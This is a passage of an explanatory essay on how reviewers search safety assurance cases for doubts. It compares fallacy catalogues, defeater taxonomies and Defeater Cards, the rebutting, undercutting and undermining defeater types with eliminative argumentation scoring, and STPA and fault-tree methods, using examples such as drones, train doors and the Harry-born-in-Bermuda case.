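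An *acceptability* fallacy involves an inference that is faulty in itself. The airspace case committed one, the fallacy of composition, when it argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Both reviewers caught this. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, give another example, the faulty analogy, in which a developer argues that a new system is safe because a similar one was, without looking at the differences. They suggest that such reasoning may have contributed to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

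In a *sufficiency* fallacy, the argument offers too little evidence. Yuan and colleagues describe a safety case that shows that engineers have mitigated the hazards but not how they identified them. The argument about hazards A and B lacked the same premise, so a reviewer with the catalogue has a name for the problem and a reason to look for it.

The 2006 version dropped the three headings. Greenwell and colleagues found that the headings gave reviewers little help, because a reviewer had to know what was wrong with an argument before choosing where to look. Some fallacies also fitted more than one heading. A fallacy of composition can often be repaired with more evidence, which makes it look like a sufficiency fallacy. The new version has eight headings that mostly follow the kind of argument being made. A reviewer who sees statistics can turn to the mathematical fallacies, such as a sample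 that is too small, and one who sees an appeal to a regulator or a standard can turn to the fallacious appeals. Pumfrey's aircraft team had a similar experience with its table of detailed guidewords.

Greenwell and colleagues filled in the new headings from five general catalogues of fallacies, which had between 32 and 107 entries each. They removed whatever seemed unlikely in a safety case and merged near-duplicates, which left 33 fallacies. They assumed that safety arguments don't contain deliberate deception, and they removed wishful thinking because nobody would put it explicitly into a safety case. These assumptions are rather generous, because organisations often write safety cases to get their own systems approved. They also removed "hasty inductive generalization", a conclusion drawn from too little evidence, because it overlapped with most of the others, even though one reviewer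 had found four examples of it.

One entry, "arguing from ignorance", applies directly to the search for hazards. It is the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence against a claim as support for the claim. The example is an argument in a safety case that all credible hazards have been identified because there is no evidence of any others. The argument is acceptable if the developers made a "sufficiently-exhaustive search" for other hazards and found none. So the catalogue can prompt a reviewer to ask whether there was a search, but the reviewer must still judge whether it was exhaustive enough.

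The review of the three cases gives some reason to want a shared list. In the case for flying closer together, only four of the 29 fallacies appear in both reviewers' notes. Much of this gap comes from how they recorded fallacies, because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring bad inference and the other marked it every time. But each also found two examples of misleading language that the other did not. Both knew something about fallacies beforehand, so background knowledge alone didn't make their searches agree. The review doesn't show whether the catalogue would have done so, and Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers to find out how much it helps.

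They describe the catalogue as extensible but not exhaustive. When a system fails, investigators can go back to its safety case, look for the faulty reasoning that hid the problem, and add any new fallacy to the list. Checklists also grow from failures, but this catalogue records lessons about the argument rather than the machine.

### Seven categories of defeater

A safety case can be free of fallacies and still be wrong, for example because a sensor is badly calibrated. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims to classify defeaters of every kind.

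The researchers searched three databases for papers from 2004 to 2024, using terms such as "safety cases", "defeaters", "fallacies" and "doubts", and followed citations to and from the most important papers. They left out the many papers that contained part of a safety case but no defeaters, and added safety arguments their own team had written for small drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers independently labelled each new defeater, then compared labels, merged the ones that overlapped and grouped the results into seven categories. The examples below are shortened versions of theirs, and all concern drones.

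| Category | What is in doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning | Two one-minute flights serve as proof that the battery can last for eight minutes |
| Contextual | Whether assumptions hold in actual use | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Evidence validity | The tests or data | The tests for maximum wind speed left out turbulent wind |
| Requirements | What the engineers asked for | The diagnostics don't check the communications system |
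| Structural | The design | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
| Adversarial | Whether someone may interfere | Someone jams the communications on purpose |
| Uncertainty | The limits of what anyone knows | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector |

Most categories have subcategories. Gohar and colleagues kept Greenwell's older headings of relevance, acceptability and sufficiency for logical fallacies. Contextual defeaters include physical faults, human errors, wrong settings and failures of monitoring. The adversarial category has one subcategory, "malicious intent", because Gohar and colleagues left the more detailed lists of attacks to security specialists.

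The uncertainty category has three subcategories. Epistemic defeaters are gaps in knowledge that more data could fill, and aleatoric defeaters come from irreducible randomness. Ontological defeaters are "unknown unknowns", factors that nobody has anticipated. This subcategory is a catch-all with the same weakness as "other than".

Gohar and colleagues then tried the taxonomy on a new safety case for a system that decides whether a drone may fly, based on the details of the mission, the weather and other conditions, and the operator's qualifications. The main claim is that the drone can safely complete its mission in the specified conditions. The trial produced example defeaters for all seven categories, many concrete enough to act on. For example, an engineer could test the drone in turbulent wind or install a second transmitter.

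The trial is a weak test of the taxonomy, though. The paper gives no count of the defeaters found and no comparison with reviewers who worked without the categories, so the same people might have found the same doubts anyway. Gohar and colleagues had also used their own drone arguments to build the taxonomy, so its fit with another drone is less surprising. The trial shows that the categories fit such a case, but not that they help people search it. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work and suggest that the taxonomy could also guide language models that generate defeaters.

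The deeper problem is that the taxonomy could include only defeaters that somebody had already noticed and written down, either in a published paper or in the team's own work. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that relying on existing literature "may reinforce known patterns of defeaters" and overlook new risks. They add that fixed categories could make reviewers less creative, especially with novel defeaters. Few safety cases are public, which narrows the list further.

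They reply that the taxonomy is flexible, and people can add new types of defeater as they emerge. That is true, and a good reason to keep the list up to date. But someone has to discover a new type by other means before anyone can add it, so the addition helps with the next safety case but comes too late for people who relied on the earlier one.

A better defence is that a new problem often belongs to an old category. A reviewer considering the category "adversarial" can ask whether someone could jam this drone, even without knowing of any drone that lost contact that way. Similarly, an engineer considering "fails to close" can identify an accident that no valve has yet caused. How far this works depends on how general the categories are. A broad heading such as "missing requirements" can cover many unrecorded problems, but it hardly narrows down where to look.

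### Defeater Cards

Vague doubts are common in practice. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) remark in *Defeater Cards* that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard form for recording each defeater, so that reviewers have to be more specific and later readers can follow the reasoning.

They reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and related subjects and drew up 16 criteria for a good record, such as where the doubt came from, which assumptions it rests on and what risk remains after the engineers have dealt with it. They arranged these under six questions:

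- **What?** The claim or evidence in doubt, a description of the defeater, and its source, such as an expert review or an incident report.
- **Why?** The reason for taking the doubt seriously or dismissing it, the assumptions behind it, and how much damage it could do to the argument.
- **Who?** The expertise of the people who examined it, and any automated tools they used.
- **When?** What triggers the problem, how often it occurs, and at which stage of the system's life.
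- **Where?** The component affected and the operating conditions.
- **How?** The ways to monitor or reduce the problem, the evidence that they work, their limitations and the remaining risk.

The top of the card also has an identification number, a date, a version, a status such as "open" or "mitigated", and the type of defeater, which can be one of the seven categories.

The first of two case studies is about a drone that flies out of its pilot's sight. The safety case claimed that the drone reliably detects other aircraft and obstacles by combining radar, a camera and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. The card records that when these sensors disagree, the drone can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". The reason given under "Why?" is that the safety case had assumed that several sensors would make up for each other's errors, but combining badly calibrated sensors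 can make the errors worse. The fix proposed under "How?" is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which the card notes isn't possible on every drone.

The second case study is about a molecular circuit built from DNA strands and meant to register the order in which chemical inputs arrive. Its output timing drifted when the input concentrations varied. According to the card, the engineers had worked out the permitted tolerances for idealised conditions that didn't allow for this variation.

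Gohar and colleagues say that the cards help to draw out doubts as well as document them. The two examples only partly support this, because in both cases testing had revealed the problem before the card was written. The team found the drone's problem by analysing simulated trials, and test flights in Arizona confirmed it. Laboratory experiments revealed the drift in the DNA circuit.

Filling in the cards did bring out the assumption behind each problem. In the DNA example, Gohar and colleagues report that filling in the "Why?" and "Where?" fields revealed assumptions that the original argument had relied on without stating. An engineer who knows the faulty assumption can check where else the safety case depends on it, though this is a more modest achievement than finding a new defeater. Gohar and colleagues describe the case studies as an initial demonstration of feasibility, and they haven't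 yet tested whether people with cards find more than people without them.

The cards could still improve later lists. Each card records how somebody discovered the doubt, so readers can tell problems that occurred in a test from ones that a reviewer only imagined. The team has published twelve more cards, covering seven systems, for others to reuse and add to. A large enough collection would give reviewers of safety cases something like the failure data that engineers have for transistors.

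It would also depend on people filling in the cards honestly. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records plenty of minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make a safety case look robust. They suggest preventing this with measures such as outside assessors, formal criteria for completeness, and software that extracts doubts from system logs and histories of past failures.

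## The case for sorting doubts by what they attack: rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters

A catalogue of known defeaters can't include a doubt that nobody has recorded. Supporters of a third approach start from the argument itself, as a HAZOP team starts from the design intent. Each step of an argument has premises, a conclusion and a rule connecting them. A rebutting defeater attacks the conclusion, an undermining defeater attacks a premise, and an undercutting defeater attacks the rule. If a step has no other parts, a reviewer can check all of it without knowing about earlier safety cases.

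### Toulmin, Pollock and Prakken

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described how people argue outside formal logic in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Someone makes a claim and offers data to support it. A general rule, which Toulmin called the warrant, connects the two, though people often leave it unstated. In Toulmin's best-known example, the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the claim is that he is a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, but Harry may have changed nationality since birth. Toulmin called such an exception a "rebuttal".

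Walton (2009), in *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, reports that Bart Verheij found five meanings of "rebuttal" in Toulmin's account. A rebuttal could be a reason to reject the conclusion, a reason to set the warrant aside or an argument against the data.

John Pollock, an American philosopher, distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters in 1970. Prakken and Horty illustrate the difference with Pollock's favourite example in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. An object looks red, which is normally a good reason to believe that it is red. Then someone points out that a red light is shining on it. The object's appearance is no longer much of a reason, because a white object would look red too. But the light is no reason to think that the object isn't red, since red things also look red in red light. Pollock called this an undercutting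 defeater. A rebutting defeater, such as a reliable witness's report that the object looked white in daylight, would support the opposite conclusion.

Pollock worked out a formal version in 1979 but didn't publish it until 1987, later explaining that "being ignorant of AI, I did not think anyone would be interested". By then, several AI researchers had independently started to study arguments whose conclusions new information can overturn.

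In Pollock's system, a critic can attack only the steps that might fail. If a step's premises logically guarantee its conclusion, nobody can rationally accept the premises and deny the conclusion, so a critic who disputes the conclusion has to look for a weakness earlier in the argument.

Prakken (2009), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, added attacks on premises and called them undermining. Prakken credits the idea to Gerard Vreeswijk and to Elvang-Göransson and colleagues, who introduced it independently in 1993. Most formal theories had let a critic attack either only the premises, because they treated the reasoning as certain, or only the inferences, because they treated the premises as certain and the reasoning as fallible. Prakken's framework allows both kinds of attack, which suits safety cases because their evidence and their reasoning can both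 be wrong.

In this framework an argument is a tree of steps. Each step uses either a strict rule, which has no exceptions, or a defeasible rule, which presumably holds. Argument *A* can attack argument *B* in three ways:

- *A* undermines *B* if *A*'s conclusion conflicts with one of *B*'s premises (other than an axiom).
- *A* rebuts *B* if *A*'s conclusion conflicts with the conclusion of any defeasible step in *B*.
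- *A* undercuts *B* if *A* concludes that a defeasible rule used in *B* doesn't apply.

Prakken distinguishes attack from defeat. A rebutting or undermining attack may fail because the argument it targets is stronger. People who work on safety cases use "defeater" more loosely, for any reason to doubt, including one that turns out to be mistaken.

### Three doubts about Harry

In their 2012 report, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University brought the three categories together for safety cases. They updated Toulmin's example to "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen".

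| Type | What it attacks | Doubt | What follows if the doubt is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim that Harry is a British citizen | Harry renounced British citizenship | The claim is false |
| Undercutting | The rule that people born in Bermuda are British citizens | Harry's parents were both Americans who hadn't legally settled in Bermuda | The rule doesn't apply to Harry, who may or may not be a citizen |
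| Undermining | The evidence that Harry was born in Bermuda | Harry was born in London | The evidence is false, but Harry may still be a citizen |

If Harry's parents were American, he could still have become a British citizen by living in Britain long enough, but his birthplace would no longer be a good reason to believe that he is one.

Only the first doubt would show that the claim is false. Goodenough and colleagues don't think this difference matters for confidence, because if any of the three doubts is true, nobody can rely on the argument as it stands. The categories do seem useful for finding doubts, since someone who asks only whether Harry has stopped being British might never look at the birth certificate.

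Other examples are harder to sort. Textbooks often use the argument "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety can fly", to which the usual objection is that Tweety is a penguin. In their 2013 paper, Goodenough and colleagues classify this objection as a rebutting defeater, but Walton says that it undercuts the argument. Prakken and Horty use it both ways. The objection rebuts the claim because most penguins can't fly, so Tweety probably can't. It also undercuts the rule, because statistics about birds in general shouldn't be applied to a bird known to be a penguin.

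The category therefore depends on what the critic concludes from a fact. The SEI report says that each defeater has exactly one type, but this holds only once someone has stated the conclusion. During a search the overlap is harmless, because a reviewer who lists the penguin under two categories has still found it. The overlap matters more when people count doubts, as the SEI report later does.

### Counting doubts

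Goodenough and colleagues write a typical step in a safety case as

if *E* then (usually) *C* unless *R*, *S*, *T*, …

where *E* is the evidence, *C* is the claim, and *R*, *S* and *T* are defeaters. They include the dots because nobody ever knows the complete set of exceptions.

Their method, later called eliminative argumentation, builds on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that people should gain confidence in a hypothesis by finding reasons to doubt it and ruling them out. On this view, a successful test adds to confidence only if it eliminates a doubt. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this into a measure. If people have identified *n* reasons for doubt and eliminated *i* of them, the "Baconian probability" of the hypothesis is *i*/*n*.

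A score of 2/4 means that two of four doubts have been ruled out and two remain. Reducing it to 1/2 would wrongly suggest that there were only two doubts and that one remains. Turning it into 50 per cent would hide how many doubts there were and suggest that the claim has an even chance of being true, though the score doesn't measure probability. A score of 0/4 means only that nobody has ruled out any of the doubts yet, and the claim may well be true. In 2013 the notation changed to 2|4, read as "two out of four", with a statement that it is not a fraction.

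The measure has some odd features. It counts every doubt equally, although the authors point out that Harry is more likely to have had foreign parents than to have renounced his citizenship. They left weighting the doubts for later work. Further evidence against a doubt also stops counting once the doubt has been eliminated, so if 15,000 successful tests rule out a doubt about reliability, another 15,000 leave the score unchanged.

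To score a claim that rests on other claims, Goodenough and colleagues pool all the doubts about the supporting claims, count any shared doubt once, and add the doubts about the step itself. They say that there will always be at least one undercutting doubt about the step from "hazards A and B are gone" to "the system is safe". Suppose reviewers have eliminated three of four doubts about hazard A and both doubts about hazard B, but haven't ruled out a hazard C. If the doubts are all different, the top claim scores

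(3 + 2 + 0) / (4 + 2 + 1) = 5/7.

A developer could add twenty trivial doubts, eliminate them all and raise the score to 25/27 without learning anything about hazard C. By 2013 Goodenough and colleagues cared less about the second number and more about which doubts remained. This is a better use of the method, and it gives developers less reason to pad the list.

### One test of a program with four blocks

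The small program from the 2012 report starts with block 1, runs either block 2 or block 3, and ends with block 4. The claim is that it contains no "egregious" errors, the kind that show up every time the faulty code runs. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 successfully.

The argument has two steps. The first goes from the test result to the claim that no block contains an egregious error. The second goes from that claim to the conclusion that the whole program is free of such errors.

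| Type | Doubt | Status after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | There is an egregious error in block 1 | Eliminated |
| Rebutting | There is an egregious error in block 2 | Eliminated |
| Rebutting | There is an egregious error in block 3 | Remains |
| Rebutting | There is an egregious error in block 4 | Eliminated |
| Undermining | The method for judging whether the test succeeded is wrong | Needs other evidence |
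| Undermining | The results are for a different version of the program | Needs other evidence |
| Undermining | The record of which blocks ran is wrong | Needs other evidence |
| Undercutting | Not all basic blocks have been identified | Needs other evidence |

The test eliminates three of the four rebutting doubts, so the score for these is 3/4. It can't eliminate the three undermining doubts, because they are about whether to trust the test. Goodenough and colleagues first illustrate the scoring by supposing that engineers have dealt with two of these three, which gives 2/3. In their full worked example, nobody has dealt with any of them, so the score is 0/3.

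The undercutting doubt about missing blocks applies to the second step. The rule in the first step is that if every block has run successfully, no block contains an egregious error. This rule follows from the definition of an egregious error, so it has no exceptions. The paper still lists the possibility of an exception as a doubt and eliminates it with a proof. The full score for the first step is therefore 4/8, made up of 3/4, 1/1 and 0/3.

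The second step is less secure. It is the inference that if no block the engineers have identified has an egregious error, then the whole program has none. This fails if the program contains a block they haven't identified. Under the paper's rule for combining scores, adding this doubt gives the top claim a score of 4/9 until somebody checks the list of blocks.

To compare this with an ordinary probability, suppose each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an egregious error. Before any test, the chance that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. After the test only block 3 is in question, so the chance is 0.999. The test has removed three of the four rebutting doubts but raised the probability by only about 0.003. Goodenough and colleagues think the count gives more insight into what the test achieved. That is reasonable, but anyone deciding whether to release the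 program would probably want to know the 0.999 as well. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people want to know how likely a system is to be safe. They would put the probability in the claim, as in "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then count doubts about that claim.

The score also depends on how the engineers divide the program. The program has two possible paths, one through block 2 and one through block 3. If the argument covers paths instead of blocks, there are two rebutting doubts, and the same test eliminates one of them. The score drops from 3/4 to 1/2, although the engineers know as much as before. Goodenough and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the scores of differently structured arguments. The hot-water tank had a similar problem, because its model coverage depended on which model the team chose.

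### Every place to attack, but not every attack

Goodenough and colleagues state in their 2013 paper that "There are only three types of defeaters". There is a good argument that the three types cover every way a single step can go wrong. If the conclusion is false, then either at least one premise is false, which an undermining doubt covers, or all the premises are true and the rule has failed in this case, which an undercutting doubt covers.

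Strictly speaking, then, a reviewer could do without rebutting doubts. If Harry was born in Bermuda and later renounced his British citizenship, the premise is true and the rule gives the wrong answer, so a doubt about the rule covers the case. But asking "How could this claim be false?" may bring to mind different problems than asking "When does this rule fail?" Pumfrey defended redundant guidewords on similar grounds.

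A reviewer may also object that an argument is irrelevant to the question, even if every step is sound. A safety case might prove that an insulin pump delivers accurate doses for ten years when the regulator wants to know whether a confused patient could misuse it. Walton reports that logic textbooks commonly list three ways to attack an argument, and considers adding irrelevance as a fourth. Walton eventually classifies it as a procedural objection rather than an attack, but a reviewer of the pump still needs to raise it.

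Doubts about what a claim means can also be hard to classify. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a newly installed electric light. The case argues that the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. Someone objects that these checks are insufficient because all three parts may work now but fail soon. Bloomfield and colleagues attach this doubt to a premise that no other checks are needed, and add that in a fuller case it would probably concern a missing definition of "OK".

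The same doubt, as in the light example, can also change type when someone rewrites the argument. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases, the premises of a step should guarantee its conclusion, so the writer has to state as a premise that the list of checks is complete. A doubt about the list then attacks that premise and is undermining. Goodenough and colleagues leave completeness to the inference rule, so for them the doubt is undercutting.

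Doubts about the conditions of use are similar. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) puts them in a separate "contextual" category, apart from doubts about a safety case's logic and its evidence. They fit the three types, but which one depends on what the developers wrote down. If a drone's safety case states that the wind will stay below a certain speed, a reviewer can attack that premise. If it doesn't, strong wind is an unstated exception to some rule. A reviewer going through the diagram will see a box about wind only in the first case.

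These complications affect the labels more than the basic argument. If we interpret them a little broadly, the three types probably cover every place where an argument's reasoning can fail, but knowing those places doesn't tell us which specific doubts to raise there.

The argument about hazards A and B has three claims, three pieces of evidence and three rules, so there are nine places to attack. A team could report complete prompt coverage after writing "Unless it doesn't work" at each one, which is the kind of defeater that Gohar and colleagues complained about. The term "undercutting" indicates that a rule may have exceptions but, like "other than" in HAZOP, gives no hint of what these might be.

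One of the nine places is also much larger than the others, because every hazard that nobody listed is an exception to the rule that a system is safe if A and B are gone. The categories lead reviewers to the right place, but reviewers still have to think of the hazards.

The same gap appears in the logic of elimination. Let *U* be the claim that the system is unsafe, and let *R*₁ to *R*ₙ be the reasons people have listed why it might be. Suppose engineers rule out every reason on the list. They can conclude that *U* is false only if

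*U* → *R*₁ ∨ *R*₂ ∨ … ∨ *R*ₙ,

which means that if the system is unsafe, at least one of the listed reasons must be true. Without this premise they commit a fallacy known as denying the antecedent. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss this fallacy and design their rules to avoid it. When the listed reasons for a claim turn out to be false, the rules generally mark the claim as "unsupported" and not as false.

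The premise is true for the small program, because an egregious error has to be in one of its blocks. An analyst can count the rebutting doubts only by first counting the blocks. The three categories of defeater don't produce the number four, though they do prompt the further doubt that someone has missed a block. Nobody can count the hazards of an insulin pump this way.

### Where the doubts come from

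The categories look most useful when reviewers apply them to particular pieces of evidence. Goodenough and colleagues give a simple procedure in which the reviewer looks for counterexamples to each claim, reasons why each piece of evidence might be invalid, and conditions under which each rule would fail.

They apply it to the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. A review by experts found no ambiguities, and logs from trials showed no user errors. The original safety case stopped there, but the procedure adds six doubts:

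- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- The review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to reveal every ambiguity.
- The people in the trials may not have been typical users.
- The conditions of use may not have been typical.

The first and third doubts undermine the evidence, and the other four undercut the inferences from it. In the example, four of the six have been dealt with, so the claim scores 4|6. The last two remain open, and both matter because a nurse working at night might misread a key that volunteers read easily in a bright office.

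This improves on stopping at the logs. But the doubt about unusual users had to come from someone who knew how user trials go wrong, because no one could infer it from the word "undercutting" alone.

Goodenough (2015) similarly analyzes software that has passed an automatic check for coding errors in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*. The undermining doubts are that the tool can't detect some errors, that somebody used it incorrectly, that a reviewer overlooked a real error in its results, or that some of the code was never checked. The undercutting doubts concern problems that this sort of check can't find, such as timing errors, a confusing user interface or mistakes in the requirements.

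Goodenough observes that all evidence of one type shares certain doubts about its validity. A reviewer could therefore keep one list of doubts for automatic code checks and another for user trials. This is probably the best way to make the categories productive, but it brings back lists drawn from experience, with their strengths and gaps. Reviewers would use the categories to decide which list to apply and where.

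Prakken gives a similar example from outside engineering. When someone argues that a statement is true because an expert said so, a standard set of six questions helps to test the argument:

| Question | Type of attack it points to |
|---|---|
| How credible is the expert as a source? | Undercutting |
| Is the person an expert in this field? | Undermining |
| What did the expert say that implies the statement? | Undermining |
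| Is the expert personally reliable? | Undercutting |
| Do other experts agree? | Rebutting |
| Did the expert rely on evidence? | Undercutting |

Prakken took the six questions from earlier work on common forms of argument and sorted them into the three types. They fit well, which supports the claim that the types are exhaustive. But someone who knew only the types would still have to think of the questions.

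### An unfinished search method

In slides from 2015, Goodenough says that an eliminative argument "Identifies all sources of doubt for an argument". This is defensible if "sources" means the argument's claims, evidence and rules. It can't mean every individual doubt, because in 2012 Goodenough and colleagues compared the search for doubts to hazard analysis and said that people can at best hope to find as many as is reasonable and practicable.

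In principle, reviewers can raise doubts forever, but in practice they stop when no further doubt seems credible. Goodenough and colleagues, who returned to this problem in 2013, admit that most people find this disturbing at first. They reply that new information can always force a revision of a safety case, and that their method makes this explicit. The reply is fair, since a later reviewer can challenge a recorded decision to stop. However, the people who judge that no credible doubts remain have often run out of ideas.

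Bloomfield and colleagues also write that a defeater for an argument is "like a hazard to a system". They add that looking for defeaters may reveal hazards that nobody had considered, but concede that a hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect".

Their own method makes little use of the three types. A reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the safety case, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The method mainly distinguishes "exact" defeaters, which state the opposite of a claim, from "exploratory" ones, which raise any other doubt. An unresolved exploratory defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, and normally the top claim too, however many other doubts people have eliminated. This is stricter than counting eliminated doubts to get a score such as 25/27, and a developer can't improve the result by adding trivial doubts.

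None of this helps a reviewer find the doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues call systematic search an important topic "akin to hazard analysis", but in May 2024 they left it to a separate document that they said was in preparation.

That document doesn't seem to have appeared by December 2026. Bloomfield and Rushby's two-page summary of their approach, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (October 2024), requires developers to refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk, but gives no procedure for finding defeaters. Their technical report *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025) is about measuring confidence. In 2026 Barrett and colleagues, who include Bloomfield, proposed "felt unease" as a heuristic for discovering defeaters. An experienced reviewer's unease may well be worth following up, but relying on it is not a systematic way to search.

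Gohar and colleagues wrote in their 2025 taxonomy that practitioners often struggle to identify defeaters systematically, partly because safety cases contain so many unstated assumptions. They warned that without a structured approach, the results depend on the reviewers' biases and expertise.

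## The case that no list is enough

Sceptics agree that an unstructured review depends too much on who takes part, but they doubt that any fixed list can solve the problem. Some accidents happen even though no part has failed and nothing has departed from the design intent. Others happen only when several small problems occur at once, but teams usually consider problems one at a time. A list may also make people less likely to think of whatever it leaves out.

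### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety engineers pay too much attention to failures. In a complex system, especially one run by software, every part can work as specified and the combination can still be dangerous. One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its software switched off the engines too soon. The landing legs jolted as they unfolded, producing a brief sensor signal that the software treated as a touchdown. Nothing had broken, so an engineer listing the ways each part could fail might never have found the problem.

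A design that works can also cause harm because of how people react to it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe flood plains where dams and levees made floods rarer. People felt safe and built more on the land, so each flood that still occurred did far more damage, and the average yearly loss rose. An engineer looking for deviations in the dams would have had little reason to think about house-building.

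Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, gives commands to keep a process within safe limits. It chooses them using a model of the process, such as a record of whether a train's doors are open. Accidents can happen when a command is wrong for the circumstances, often because the model is wrong or incomplete.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a search method based on this idea. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, set out its four steps and apply them to the doors of a train:

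1. The analysts decide which losses and hazards to consider and where the system ends. For the train, one hazard is that a door closes on a person. Another is that it opens while the train is moving or outside a station, and the third is that passengers can't get out in an emergency.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what information comes back. Here a controller sends commands to the door's motor, and sensors report the door's position and whether anyone is in the doorway.
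3. They take each command and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about and write requirements to prevent it.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the command "open door". The first row comes from Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, and the others are illustrative.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
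|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | Someone is standing in the doorway as the door closes | Door closes on a person |
| The controller gives it | The train is moving | Door opens while the train is moving |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The door opens only after smoke has filled the carriage | Passengers can't get out |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The motor stops with the door half open during a fire | Passengers can't get out |

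Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani give two possible causes for the first row. One is that a sensor doesn't detect the person, which an FMEA could also find. In response, they require the sensor's probability of failure to be below 0.01 a year and have something monitor the sensor.

The other cause is that nobody designed the controller to reopen the door for a person in the doorway. The controller does what its designers intended, so a HAZOP team might find no deviation. The new requirement is for the controller to give the "open door" command whenever someone is in the doorway and the door is partly open.

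### STPA has a list too

STPA's four ways a command can be unsafe look a lot like guidewords, especially "omission", "commission", "early" and "late" in SHARD, Pumfrey's version of HAZOP for software. STPA adds a prompt for how long a command lasts but has no separate prompt for a wrong value.

The more important difference is how analysts use the words. A SHARD analyst mostly looks for ways a message could depart from what the designers intended, whereas an STPA analyst looks for circumstances in which a command would be dangerous, whether or not anyone intended it. Leveson's case is therefore a strong objection to looking only for failures and deviations, but a weaker one to lists in general. Part of the dispute is about which list to use and what to apply it to.

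STPA's list is also logically tidy, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and any command it gives has to start and stop at some time. But an analyst can't learn from the words "doesn't give it" that people stand in doorways. Somebody has to think of such circumstances, as somebody had to think of the siphon in the refuelling example.

The analysts also have to choose the losses and draw the control structure. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani list three accidents: a passenger falls out, a closing door hits someone, or a passenger is trapped in an emergency. The list omits a passenger whose coat catches in the closed door and who is dragged along the platform. The omission hardly matters in a teaching example, but analysts who checked every command against only these three accidents could miss the dragging hazard.

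Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's sample safety case explicitly assumes that the control structure provides the knowledge needed to identify unsafe commands. They also warn that analysts commonly miss scenarios and causes in STPA's fourth step, which takes expertise and time. Comparative studies can test whether STPA still finds more than HAZOP or FMEA in practice.

### Two deviations at once

The HAZOP grid for Kletz's feed line had 35 cells. If a team wanted to consider every pair of deviations as well, it would have

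35 × 34 / 2 = 595

pairs to discuss. At a minute each, this would take almost ten hours for one node. The numbers grow much faster for a whole plant, as the table shows for an invented one with 20 such nodes.

| What the team considers | One node | 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Single deviations | 35 | 700 |
| Pairs | 595 | 244,650 |
| Groups of three | 6,545 | 56,921,900 |

Discussing every pair for the whole plant for one minute each would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. About 95% of these pairs involve two different nodes, so a team that works through the plant node by node would not normally discuss them.

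The team could cut these numbers considerably. Fourteen of the 35 cells in the feed line's grid were empty, and the other 21 make only 210 pairs. Some of those pairs are impossible, since a flow can't be zero and too high at the same time.

The team can't safely drop a pair of problems just because each looks harmless on its own. Suppose the settling tank has a high-level alarm. Too much flow may seem acceptable because the alarm will warn the operator, and a dead alarm may seem acceptable because it doesn't cause an overflow. If both happen together, the tank overflows and nobody notices.

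Supporters of structured methods reply that an analyst who works back from the overflow in a fault tree can find such combinations without going through all the pairs. Lecture slides from the University of Nottingham define a "minimal cut set" as a list of component failures that is just enough to make the system fail. In one example, a system with components *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* has two minimal cut sets:

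- *B* and *D*
- *A*, *B* and *C*

Four components can fail in 15 combinations. Five of these make the system fail, and each contains at least one of the two minimal sets. No single failure is enough, so an FMEA that considered failures only one at a time would find none that stops the system.

NASA's history supports this reply. The agency's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) records that NASA had chosen to rely on FMEA and other qualitative methods for its safety assessments. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, it recognised the importance of fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment and began to use them more.

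Teams can also select the pairs most worth studying. The US Department of Defense, for example, told FMEA analysts to consider a second failure if nobody would notice the first. Failures that share a cause are also worth studying. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, according to Slovic and colleagues, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables weren't kept apart. If each system had a one in a hundred chance of failing, all five would fail together only once in ten billion times, but that calculation assumes the failures are independent, and here they had the same cause.

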